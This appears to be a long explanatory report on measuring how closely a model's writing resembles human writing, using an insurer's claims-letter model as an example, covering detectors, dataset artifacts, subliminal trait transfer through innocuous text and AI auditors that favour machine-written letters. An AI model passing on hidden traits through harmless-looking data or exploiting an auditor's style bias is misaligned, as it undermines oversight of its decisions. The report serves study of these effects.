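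Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond pass or fail* that a judge can fail either because the text contains no information about its source or because the judge doesn't use the information that is there. To separate the two, they collected answers from people and from GPT models to questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings. A simple statistical classifier using features such as length, typos and punctuation could tell GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, so the answers did contain information about their source. Human judges still did only modestly better than chance, while GPT-5 did far better than they did as a judge. When GPT-4 was asked to pick the human answer from pairs of one human answer and one GPT-4 answer, it was reliably wrong, because it took longer answers to be human when they were mostly GPT-4's.

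People are sometimes better judges than machines. In speech, *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that nine AI models averaged 45% accuracy at telling human from machine dialogue, against 73% for people. Human accuracy also depends on the setting. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022) found that people reading finished conversations did little better than chance, but that people who could question GPT-3.5-Turbo and a human live were right every time. GPT-3.5-Turbo was an older model, and it lacked the persona that fooled Jones and Bergen's interrogators, who could also ask whatever they liked.

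*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Finnish Turing test, illustrates the more ordinary problem of a small sample. The researchers expected Finnish language and culture to help judges identify the model, but the judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The model passed by the test's own criterion. With so few games, however, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, so the result doesn't rule out a fair amount of skill.

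People and programs miss different things, so a reviewer who wants to know how closely the model's writing resembles the clerks' should use the best available detectors of several kinds.

### What to check before trusting a score

Most of the ways in which a score can mislead are easy to check, provided that whoever ran the test kept good records. A reviewer should ask:

- *How much text went into each verdict?* The answer should include the length of each sample and the number of samples that the detector combined. A score from long essays says little about two-line emails.

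- *What prompts did the model get?* They should match the ones it will have in use. Prompts can also distort comparisons between models. Zhang and colleagues' detector scored higher on instruction-tuned models than on their base versions, but for three of the four datasets the two kinds of model also got differently worded prompts, which may account for part of the gap.

- *Did the people and the model write about the same things?* If the clerks' letters concern car accidents and the model's concern burst pipes, a detector can succeed by looking for the word "pipe". Zhang and colleagues avoided this by having the models respond to the same questions and story prompts as the people.

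- *How often does the detector flag human text?* AUROC doesn't settle this. Suppose that one detector ranks 10% of human texts above every machine text and makes no other mistakes, while another ranks 10% of machine texts below every human text and makes no other mistakes. Both have an AUROC of 0.9. The second can catch 90% of machine texts without a single false alarm, but the first can't catch any without also flagging a tenth of the human texts.

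- *How well does the detector tell people apart?* The reviewer can run the same test on two groups of clerks. If it separates them about as well as it separates the model from the clerks, the model's score is no sign of anything unusual.

- *How did the human text reach the test, and who cleaned it?* Copying and converting files can leave marks that have nothing to do with how people write.

This last problem has inflated scores in published research. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* traced the near-perfect scores on some collections of scientific abstracts to how the compilers had gathered the text. The human abstracts kept the line breaks and double spaces of their source files, while the machine abstracts came straight from the models, often as a single block. In one collection, checking only for a double space classified 99% of the abstracts correctly.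 A later version of the collection fixed the double spaces, but 91% of its human abstracts still contained line breaks, compared with 26% of the machine ones.

A similar flaw affects HC3, a widely used collection of human and ChatGPT answers. *Multiscale Positive-Unlabeled Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023) reported that its human answers have stray spaces before punctuation marks and its ChatGPT answers don't. Checking for a space before a full stop identified human sentences with an F1 score of 82% (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms). Zhang and colleagues took one of their four datasets from HC3. The version of their detector that scored 0.983 removes spaces only at the beginning and end of a text, and one of its 97 features is the share of certain punctuation marks with a space before them. Some of that 0.983 may therefore come from how someone processed the Reddit posts in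 HC3.

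## Finding which differences a detector uses and what remains without them

Once the insurer's reviewer has a reliable score, the next step is to find out which differences produce it. A detector that scores 0.98 might be relying on line breaks, or on the model refusing more claims than the clerks do. To tell these cases apart, the reviewer can remove one kind of difference from both sets of letters, train a new detector on what is left, and see how far the score falls.

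### Removing one layer at a time

It helps to sort the differences into five layers, starting with the most superficial.

| Layer | Examples in a claims letter | What to keep after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Dashes, curly quotes, bold type, line breaks | The words, as uniform plain text |
| Wording | Favorite phrases, variety of vocabulary, word length | The meaning of each sentence, in standard words |
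| Emotional tone | Warmth, irritation, apology | Neutral statements |
| Content | Which facts, reasons and options the letter mentions, and in what order | The outcome alone |
| Decision | Pay, refuse, ask for more documents | Nothing |

The reviewer starts with letters about the same claims, trains a detector on some of them and scores it on the rest. The reviewer then makes the formatting of all the letters uniform and trains a second detector that has never seen the originals. The next step also removes differences in wording, and the process continues through the remaining layers in the table. The drop in score at each step shows roughly how much that layer contributed. Any score that remains comes from deeper layers or from surface cues that the reviewer forgot to remove. Both sets of letters must be treated the same way, since cleaning up only the model's letters would create a new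 difference.

Retraining the detector at every step is essential. A detector that relies entirely on dashes will score 0.5 once they are removed, even if the model refuses twice as many claims as the clerks do. A new detector trained on text without dashes may detect the difference in refusals.

Changing the text a detector is trained on can greatly change its score. Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, tested a ready-made social media detector on short posts about disasters, and it scored 0.521, close to guessing. They then kept the detector's internal representation of the text and retrained only its final step on posts about other disasters, which raised its score on the original posts to 0.817. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of their detector on a single model, Claude Sonnet 4. It scored 0.301 on text from a much older model, OPT-IML, meaning it usually ranked that model's writing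 as more human than people's. A version trained on all 17 of their models scored 0.725 on the same text.

A quicker check compares two detectors on the unaltered letters. The detector in *SV-Detect* (2026) uses a language model's internal representations of a text. The paper compares it with a simple classifier that uses only a fixed list of surface patterns, such as dashes, headings and words like "Moreover", and attributes the gap between their scores to signal outside the list. This gap is easy to misinterpret, because any surface habit missing from the list will look like a deeper difference.

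### Typography, the best case for harmless style

SurfacePrint, the program that produced the 0.983 in the insurer's case, tests the formatting layer almost exclusively. Zhang and colleagues gave it 97 features: 22 for punctuation and other typography in ordinary prose, 25 for Markdown (the plain-text marks that chat programs turn into headings and bold type), 24 for mathematical notation, 20 for computer code and 6 for spacing. A typical feature is the share of apostrophes that are curly. A few of the code features go beyond typography, such as whether a programmer builds a list with a loop or in a single expression, but hardly any features depend on the words a writer chooses.

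The classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of 300 small decision trees. It learned from 8,000 human posts and 470 texts from each of 17 models dating from December 2022 to May 2026. The four datasets contain StackExchange answers to programming and mathematics questions, and simple explanations and short stories from Reddit. The 0.983 was measured on new texts from the same datasets.

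Zhang and colleagues then removed one layer of differences by deleting every space, tab and line break. The retrained classifier scored 0.889, down from 0.983. The drop probably overstates what spacing alone contributes, because without line breaks a program also can't tell where a list or heading starts. The five yes-or-no tests that reach 0.75 by themselves form a single small tree. They check for bold marks, typographic dashes, one way of marking off an equation, code inside a sentence, and Markdown symbols with a backslash in front.

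Zhang and colleagues concede that a simple normalization pass over spacing, punctuation and markup would largely defeat their program. This is a weakness in a detector, but it should reassure the insurer, because the pass changes no words and therefore no decisions. The differences it removes are superficial, which makes SurfacePrint the best available example of a very high score with a harmless cause.

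A new detector would probably still work on the normalized text, although it would be even better news if it failed. Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how predictable a text is to another language model, averaged 0.950 on the same texts with their typography intact. Some of its success may therefore also come from formatting, but probably not all of it. Detectors of this type tended to do worse on newer models while SurfacePrint did better, which suggests that typography is a growing share of what is easy to detect.

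Some of the signal may also come from how the human text was prepared. The stray spaces in the HC3 collection can't explain the 0.889, since that version of the test had no spaces, but other preparation steps could have affected it. For example, software that turns curly quotes into straight ones, or drops bold marks when it saves a web page as plain text, makes people look as if they never used them. Zhang and colleagues took their human posts from existing collections and report no check for this.

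Zhou and Zhan's disaster posts illustrate how much data preparation can matter. They built 3,000 sets, each with a human post and an AI post that a small language model had written from the same facts. In the first version, database labels such as "earthquake" or "None" had leaked into 43% of the original human posts and 31% of the factual AI posts. In their separate collection for training detectors, disaster labels had leaked into 87% of the human posts and 17% of the AI ones, so a detector could have done very well there by using the labels.

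Zhou and Zhan removed the labels, but differences remained. A classifier that saw only seven surface markers (retweet marks, user mentions, hashtags, links, dashes and two measures of length) still scored 0.784 at separating the original human posts from the factual AI posts. Their retrained detector scored 0.733 on the same comparison. When they removed all of these markers except length and trained it again, its score fell to 0.594. The cleaning had created some of the markers. For example, deleting an invented user name from an AI post could leave a bare "RT" behind. Differences in length may have contributed to the 0.594. All the AI posts came from one small model that Zhou and Zhan had trained to write such posts, so the low score is weak evidence of how detectable other models' posts would be.

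### Wording

Wording is harder to dismiss as style, because the words that give a text its distinctive style also carry its meaning. Wording and formatting also overlap. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) found that em dashes persist when users tell a model to avoid formatting, and explains that dashes don't count as formatting under such an instruction. A dash is also part of a sentence's structure, so removing it properly may mean rewriting the sentence.

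The broadest evidence on wording comes from *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026), which measured 284 features of texts by people and by 30 language models in ten domains, including news, stories, reviews and scientific writing. The researchers sorted the features into eleven groups and retrained the detector without each group in turn. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for human and machine texts.

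Removing the three measures of lexical richness (the variety of a text's vocabulary) lowered the detector's score from 83.2% to 68.9%. Removing any other group of features lowered it by at most 1.5 points, and removing the 36 features for emotion lowered it by only 0.1. In a harder test with new kinds of text and new models, the three measures alone scored 89.4%, compared with 81.1% for all 284 features together. Many of the other features apparently reflected peculiarities of the training texts. Their usefulness depended on the kind of text and the family of models, so a feature that helps detect a model's news stories may be useless for detecting its letters.

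These results also show that removing one layer at a time can understate how much information each layer carries. Removing any one of the other ten groups made little difference, but together they still reached 68.9% without lexical richness. When several cues carry the same information, removing one changes little because the detector can still use the others. The reviewer should therefore also train a detector on each layer alone.

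A narrow vocabulary may be a harmless habit. In refusal letters, however, it could also mean that the model gives everybody the same three reasons. Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, argues that style and meaning are "not cleanly separable". The argument has three steps:

1. Language models repeat phrases more than people do. In two samples of about eight million words each, Massaro found 69 different four-word sequences for every 100 in the machine text and 89 for every 100 in the human text. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the machine sample and 870 times in the human one.
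2. Identical sequences of words make identical claims, and different sequences make different claims.
3. So in the same number of words, people are likely to express more ideas.

Massaro calls the second step a coarse assumption, and it is too coarse to support the conclusion. "We are refusing your claim" and "Your claim has been unsuccessful" have no four-word sequence in common, but they announce the same decision. Many of the phrases that models overuse are transitions with little content, which a writer can repeat without losing any ideas. A weaker version of the argument still holds. If a model never uses a certain kind of sentence, it may never express what those sentences are used to express. For example, a model that never writes "I may have got this wrong" could have a verbal habit, or it could be failing to admit mistakes.

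Having a language model reword all the letters is the obvious way to remove differences in wording, but somebody should check a sample to make sure the reasons and decisions are still the same. Massaro cites work by Abdulhai and colleagues, who found that language models asked to edit people's writing changed the argument as well as the style.

Subject to that caution, *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest worked example of the procedure, though it compares models with one another, not with people. Its classifier had to identify which of eight models, each from a different family, had written a response, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The classifier was right 81% of the time on the raw text and 67% after the researchers cropped the beginning and end of each response and removed formatting, capital letters and punctuation.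 Accuracy fell to 56% when a language model also reworded the responses. Nearly two-thirds of the classifier's advantage over guessing remained after both steps.

The classifier's accuracy depended heavily on what the models were asked to write. When Modarres and colleagues tested it on prompts it hadn't trained on, it was right about 95% of the time for arguments and advice, but only 36% of the time when the models were asked to rewrite a given passage. A rewriting task leaves a model few choices. Claims letters that follow a strict template may do the same, and if so, a detector that still succeeds on them deserves closer examination.

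### Emotional tone

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tried to make models write like particular people on social media and found that differences in emotional tone were hard to remove. In their paper, *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, nine open-weight models wrote one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of a given user or group of similar users. They then tested whether a classifier based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, could tell these replies from human ones.

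With a description of the user in the prompt, which Pagan and colleagues took as the state of the art, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. They compared five setups, each of which added something to the one before:

- a bare request for a reply
- a description of the user
- examples of the user's earlier replies
- relevant context from the user's earlier posts
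- fine-tuning, meaning further training on human replies

After all the optimization attempts, the classifier was still right 70–80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fine-tuning, the step most like ordinary imitation learning, had mixed effects and made some models easier to detect.

To find out how the AI replies differed from human ones, Pagan and colleagues trained a second classifier on features people can interpret. Before optimization, toxicity (a program's estimate of how abusive a reply is) was among the leading cues on all three platforms, and hashtags and emojis were strong cues on X. After optimization, hashtags and emojis became less important, and average word length became the leading cue on all three platforms. A detector that still relied on hashtags would have missed this change. Toxicity remained a cue and became more important on X and Reddit.

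Pagan and colleagues also counted words in 194 categories of topic and feeling. Two of the less detectable models, Llama-3.1-8B and Apertus, were among those that differed from people in the most categories. Ranking the models by detection score alone would have put these two near the top for human-likeness. Optimization greatly reduced the number of categories that differed, but positive emotion still differed on Bluesky and X, and negative emotion still differed on Reddit.

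The replies that were hardest to detect were also less faithful to what people had actually said. Pagan and colleagues measured how close each machine reply was in meaning to the reply the person had written, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In the least detectable setups, the median fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. These drops are small, the scores were low to begin with, and a person who answered the same post on another day wouldn't match their own first reply either. But if the insurer's vendor reports that a new version of the model is harder to detect, the reviewer should check whether its letters still say the right things.

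Eight of the nine models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The ninth had 70 billion and did no better, but all nine are far less capable than the best current systems, which may handle emotion differently.

Whether a difference in tone is harmless depends on its direction and the job. A model that is never rude imitates the clerks less exactly but probably writes better replies. But a refusal that is too cheerful may leave a customer unsure whether the answer was no, and a cold one may discourage a customer who has good grounds to appeal.

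### Content and structure

Some detectors can work from what a text says and how it is organized, without its typography or wording. For *SlopShape*, Madler (2026) collected 2,250 company blog posts from before ChatGPT's release and had five language models write a version of each from a short brief. Another language model then answered a fixed set of questions about every post, such as what points it made, in what order and with what evidence. Madler left out the questions about writing style. The human and AI posts also differed in format, so Madler reformatted some posts without changing anything else and dropped 11 questions whose answers changed.

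The detector used only the remaining 176 questions and separated human from AI posts with a macro-F1 of 97.0% on companies it hadn't seen in training. The score was 96.1% after each model had reworded its own posts. Madler repeated the method of StoryScope, an earlier study of fiction that reached 93.2% without stylistic features.

A model's texts can differ from people's in what they say and how they argue, even when formatting and wording play almost no part. Some of this difference may arise because the human bloggers knew their companies and customers, while the models had only a brief and no experience with customers to draw anecdotes from. A fair test at the insurer would give the model the same file the clerk had.

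A difference in content may also have no effect on the decision. Two letters can give the same reasons in a different order, with the same payment. But one letter might instead omit a reason that would have led to a larger payment. A detector that finds differences in content gives the reviewer good reason to compare the decisions, but it can't replace that comparison.

### A robot that is harder to detect because it fails

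A low detection score can mislead as badly as a high one. In the block-stacking example from *Against mimicry*, a human stacks the blocks fast in 95% of trials and knocks them over in the rest. The robot can only knock them over or take seven seconds longer to stack them. Suppose its designers have to choose between a policy that always fails and one that stacks slowly in 95% of trials and fails in 5%, which succeeds exactly as often as the human.

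| Measure | Always fails | Stacks slowly 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 0% | 95% |
| Best possible AUROC | 0.975 | 0.999 |
| KL(robot‖human) | about 3.0 nats | infinite |
| Total variation distance | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Best possible AUROC, ignoring speed | 0.975 | 0.5 |

The best detector for the failing robot ranks a collapse as more robot-like than a fast stack. In 95% of comparisons, the human has stacked the blocks and the detector ranks the pair correctly. In the other 5%, both piles have collapsed, and a tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.95 + 0.025 = 0.975.

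The detector always identifies the slow robot when the robot succeeds, which contributes 0.95. In the remaining 5% of the robot's trials, the pile collapses. The detector is then right if the human stacked fast (0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475) and ties if the human also failed (half of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.00125). The sum is 0.99875.

The KL divergence KL(robot‖human) also favors the failing robot, because a single slow stack proves that a robot did it. The reverse, KL(human‖robot), is infinite for both robots, because neither ever stacks fast.

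Total variation distance is 0.95 for both robots, because the largest gap is in stacking fast, which the human does 95% of the time and neither robot ever does. It would also be 0.95 for any mixture of the two policies. The useless robot therefore scores better on two of the measures and ties on the third.

The layer-removal procedure gets this case right. If the designers decide that speed doesn't matter and record only whether the blocks ended up stacked, the slow robot has the same success rate as the human, and no detector can beat 0.5. A detector can still score 0.975 on the failing robot. But this works only if the designers know that speed is irrelevant. If the blocks were on a moving belt, the extra seven seconds could be the most important difference.

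An insurer could make the same mistake with letters. Its clerks occasionally send a short note saying they need more time. A model that sent only these notes would never pay a claim, but it might be harder to detect than one that settled every claim correctly and used too many dashes.

Christiano's later proposal, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, would remove this kind of difference by having the human stack slowly too. The method works only for tasks that the human and the machine can do in ways the evaluator can't tell apart. If the human can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the method fails even though both can move. The insurer can apply it more easily by having its clerks and the model fill in the same form, which would remove most of the formatting differences before anyone trains a detector.

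### When training rewards the wrong cues

Robotics researchers have trained systems using detectors that relied on irrelevant cues. In adversarial imitation learning, the imitator is rewarded for behavior that a discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) studied this problem with simulated robot arms that learned from 100 human demonstrations of each task.

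Early in training, the discriminator can identify the robot by its clumsiness. As the robot improves, its movements become less informative, and the discriminator relies more on features unrelated to the task. The reward then no longer reflects which movements are good, and the robot's performance suffers. A better imitator can therefore push its detector toward irrelevant cues, which is one reason not to assume that a good imitator's remaining differences are important.

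In one experiment, Żołna and colleagues added two unnecessary blocks to a task in which a robot had to lift a red block. The standard method worked without the extra blocks but failed with them. The discriminator had reached perfect accuracy by memorizing where the blocks lay at the start of each of the 100 demonstrations. It classified new human demonstrations as the robot's because their starting positions weren't among those it had memorized. When Żołna and colleagues started the robot's trials from the same positions as the demonstrations, this cue disappeared and the robot learned much better.

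Differences in background can cause the same problem. *SeMAIL* (2023) describes a simulated cheetah that learned from video demonstrations whose backgrounds differed from its own. When the discriminator's input included the background, the discriminator gave the cheetah's behavior almost no chance of being the expert's, so the cheetah got almost no useful reward. When the input included only information relevant to the task, the discriminator's estimate was close to 50%, and its output could guide the learning.

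To fix this, Żołna and colleagues collected images that differed only in irrelevant ways and trained the discriminator to be unable to tell them apart. They used the first ten frames of each trial, before the robot or the human had done much, so a discriminator that could tell these frames apart had to be using something other than skill. With this restriction, the robot solved the task with the extra blocks and did better than the human demonstrators.

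The insurer's reviewer can use this idea as a test. Every claims letter begins with a date, a reference number and a greeting, which normally come before any sign of the decision. If a detector can tell the model's letters from the clerks' using these lines alone, it is using a cue that probably has nothing to do with how the model or the clerks settle claims. The reviewer can then make these lines identical in all the letters and retrain the detector.

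The excerpt has to be short enough to exclude the decision. Żołna and colleagues found that using one to 20 early frames worked well, but that performance gradually declined with more, presumably because the later frames showed some of the task itself. Similarly, a reviewer who treats the whole first paragraph as irrelevant may remove the sentence with the decision to refuse the claim.

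## Checking whether differences in wording carry or cause behavior

Suppose the insurer's reviewer removes one layer after another and finds that the detector relied only on punctuation and a few frequently used phrases. These patterns could still matter. They could carry information about how the model tends to act, change how people and programs respond to the letters, or be by-products of training that also changed how the model settles claims.

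### Traits hidden in harmless text

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that text can carry a trait that no reader would find in it. They called the effect *subliminal learning*, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a language model, the *teacher*, to love cats and think about them all the time.
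2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tune another model, the *student*, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student about its favorite animal in 50 different ways.

The student often names the teacher's favorite animal. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the best-known case, students of a teacher that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Teachers with a broad tendency to misbehave passed that tendency on through number lists too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

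Filtering out mentions of the teacher's trait doesn't stop the student from learning it, because the number lists contain none. The student seems to learn the trait from a few "divergence tokens", positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Nief and colleagues cite an experiment in which the student no longer learned the trait when its training skipped these positions.

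Cloud and colleagues' transfer also worked only between models that had started from the same parameters, as *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) notes. This is plausibly because the same parameters produce both the numbers and the preference, so a copy of the teacher that learns to match the numbers shifts its preference too, while an unrelated model would match them in some other way. A 2025 post by Draganov and colleagues, *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, reports a partial exception, in which ordinary-looking text passed on positive feelings about New York City or Stalin to models from other families. But Gisler and colleagues point out that this text still had associations with its subject after filtering, so the students may have learned from its content.

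Gisler and colleagues' own experiment is closer to the insurer's problem, because it varied the wording but not the meaning. They told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love dolphins and then had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. They kept only paraphrases that another model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness, and removed any that mentioned dolphins or related words. A copy of GPT-4.1 nano trained on 10,000 of these paraphrases named dolphins 19.1 points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model without that instruction. When the sentences insulted dolphins instead, the rise was still 18.1 points. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

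So a difference that leaves the meaning of every sentence intact can still carry a trait. This could matter if the insurer used the letters to train the model's next version, which would probably be closely related to the current one, but it doesn't make the letters dangerous to customers. It also isn't evidence that a model picks up hidden traits from human demonstrators, since people and models don't share starting parameters.

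### Whether the effect depends on one training method

In June 2026, Nief and colleagues attributed subliminal learning to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If *W₀* is one of the model's weight matrices, the new matrix is

*W* = *W₀* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

where *B* and *A* are thin matrices, *α* sets the size of the change, and the rank *r* limits how complex the change can be. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank 8 means training about 66,000 numbers and not 16.8 million.

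Nief and colleagues found that transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks and strongest in between, at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. Transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights (full fine-tuning). It also depended heavily on context. A student trained with a system prompt (a standing instruction) calling it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when tested with a prompt calling it Qwen.

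A forum post the following month, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, disputed the part about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank. The post's experiments reproduced their result at that rate, but low-rank models also acquired the trait when the rate was tuned separately. High ranks and full fine-tuning needed more data. With 250,000 examples, models acquired the trait at every rank, and full fine-tuning approached the same level as its data grew toward a million examples. Training 40 times on the same 10,000 examples was less effective than training twice on 25,800 different ones.

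The effect therefore also occurs without LoRA, although LoRA makes it appear with much less data. The post didn't challenge the finding about context, which still stands. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in all eight new training tasks tested, though in a summarizing task a preference for whales transferred almost perfectly and a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, another forum post, calls the effect "very brittle" and notes that nobody can yet reliably predict which traits will transfer.

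The reviewer can use the effect to test whether the model's wording carries information about how it settles claims. The reviewer trains one copy of the model's starting version on the model's letters about routine claims that the clerks would have decided as the model did. The reviewer trains a second copy on letters about the same claims from a version of the model already known to decide as the clerks do. If the two copies then decide new claims differently, the letters carried information that their content didn't show.

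Finding no difference is only weak evidence that there is no effect, because a wrong prompt, a poor learning rate or too little data can hide one. Relying on sampled answers can hide it too. In one run in the July post, the student almost never answered "cat" for a thousand training steps, while the probability it gave to that word rose steadily. The reviewer should therefore check the probabilities as well as the answers. Examining the student's weights may also help. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reads a trait from a trained student's weights. The method identified the trait of nearly every student tested, including traits that never appeared in the images those students helped to generate.

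### When other models read the letters

Wording can also have consequences through its readers. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had language models choose between two items, one with a description by a person and one with a description by a model. In fact both descriptions were of the same item. The researchers used 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and showed each pair in both orders. They also asked people to choose, in case the machine descriptions were simply better. With descriptions by GPT-4, the machine version won this often:

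| Item | Models choosing | People choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The gap for products is very large, but the human figures come from only 13 research assistants, about six for each kind of item. The test also didn't fully isolate wording. The models wrote product descriptions from a list of facts taken from the human description, but for films they had only the title and year, so the film summaries may have differed in content. In *Reply to Yu et al* (2025), an answer to a published critique, the researchers accept that the models may be reacting to "stylistic regularities" and not to the author's identity. They add that this would still be a mistake, because the models would be treating a description's style as evidence about the product.

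Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested whether each model favored its own writing. Laurito and colleagues had used the same five models as writers and choosers, so Žatuchin could account for how attractive each model's text was to all five and how much each chooser liked machine text in general. After these adjustments, the models preferred their own text by 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The data would very probably have revealed a preference of 5 points. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time. Žatuchin has a commercial interest in the answer, as the head of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the calculation uses Laurito and colleagues' public data. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

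### Do models recognize their own writing?

The idea that models favor their own text because they recognize it goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries and asked each model which summary it had written and which was better. They matched punctuation and initial capitals to the human summaries so the models couldn't rely on them. GPT-4 recognized its own summary 73.5% of the time (guessing would give 50%). After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 got above 90%, and the better a fine-tuned model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

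Later studies have weakened both halves of this account. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (*Know Thyself?*, 2025) asked ten newer models, including GPT-5, which of the ten had written a text. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. For 500-word texts, nearly 98% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though those models had written only 40% of the texts. Choosing among ten models is harder than choosing between two summaries. Panickssery and colleagues also found that only GPT-4 did much better than chance when models saw one summary at a time.

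Models' preference for their own answers also shrinks under better controls. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) noted that a model may choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, rather than because the answer is its own. They replaced the model's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model and measured how often the model chose the replacement. About half of the earlier findings they re-examined lost statistical significance. On reading questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 33.5%, which was 7.6 points lower than it gave the other models' inferior answers.

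Some self-preference is also deserved. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, largely because those answers were better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), apparent self-preference among ten recent models disappeared with controls in place. But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model ranked its own medical answers more favorably than outside models ranked the same answers. Hiding the author's identity made little difference, so the models may have been responding to style or to the kinds of evidence they prefer.

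The cleanest evidence that wording itself affects these judgments comes from *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper measured self-preference as the difference between how often a model chose its own answer and how often a panel of other models chose that answer. Another model then rewrote both answers in the same style, with little change in meaning. For one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, self-preference fell from 18.7% to 7.2%. Style apparently accounted for more than half of this model's self-preference, although the rewriting may have removed other cues too.

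This matters to the insurer if a second model audits the first one's letters. An auditor that rates machine prose more highly might approve a poor decision because the letter explaining it reads well. The University of Maryland's Smith School (2026) describes a similar concern in hiring, where a model that screens résumés may favor ones it wrote.

To test whether style affects the auditor's decisions, the reviewer can write up each decision twice, once in the clerks' style and once in the model's, with the same facts and outcome. The auditor sees one version of each, and the reviewer compares the approval rates for the two styles. If the auditor has to choose between two letters, it should see them in both orders, since GPT-4 reversed 25% of its preferences and Llama 2 reversed 89% when Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order of the summaries. The reviewer should also run the test with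 human readers, including customers, who may give up more easily after one style of refusal than another.

### One cause with two effects

A difference in wording might accompany a change in behavior without carrying or causing it, because the same training produced both. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains why this is likely. Post-training adjusts the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so the result is a different policy, though people often picture it as a thin layer of manners over an unchanged model.

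The reviewer can't use correlation alone to distinguish this case from one where the style affects the decisions. Suppose the vendor has an early version of its model and a later one with more post-training. The early version uses bullet points in 10% of its letters and refuses 20% of borderline claims. The later version uses bullet points in 90% and refuses 30%. Within each version, a letter with bullet points is no more likely to be a refusal than one without. If the reviewer mixes equal numbers of letters from both, 29% of those with bullet points are refusals (0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 20%), compared with 21% of the rest. Bullet points predict refusals in the mixed sample only because the later version uses them more often and also refuses more often.

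If the vendor then deletes the bullet points, the later version still refuses 30% of borderline claims, but its letters are harder to detect and the reviewer has lost a clue that something had changed.

Some evidence suggests that training can change both tone and conduct. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), researchers gave a base model and several fine-tuned versions of it the same conversations, in which the user had rejected the model's work seven times. Every fine-tuned version sounded less frustrated than the base model and also misbehaved less, by 16.3 percentage points in one case. Because the conversations were identical, they can't explain these differences. But the experiment doesn't show whether the calmer tone contributed to the better conduct, and a filter that only made the base model's replies sound calmer might not have reduced the misbehavior.

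*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) describes another pair of changes that arise in post-training. Post-trained models write more predictable text than base models, and they also respond differently to their own text. Each of five large models predicted the next word more confidently after its own answers than after another model's, even though models mostly fail to name themselves as the author when asked. In OLMo-3, an open model, this difference in confidence was essentially absent before post-training, appeared with the first stage, and grew in the later ones.

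### Changing one thing at a time

To separate these possibilities, the reviewer can change the wording alone and measure the decisions, then change the decisions alone and measure detectability.

A reviewer testing whether wording affects a decision has to change the wording before the model decides, since deleting bullet points from a finished letter can't alter the decision in it. If the model writes notes on a claim first, the reviewer can reword the notes, keep every fact, and let the model continue to a decision. Fine-tuning the model to write plainly is riskier because it may change more than the style. Nief and colleagues mention models that sometimes adopted the persona of an earlier century after training on outdated bird names.

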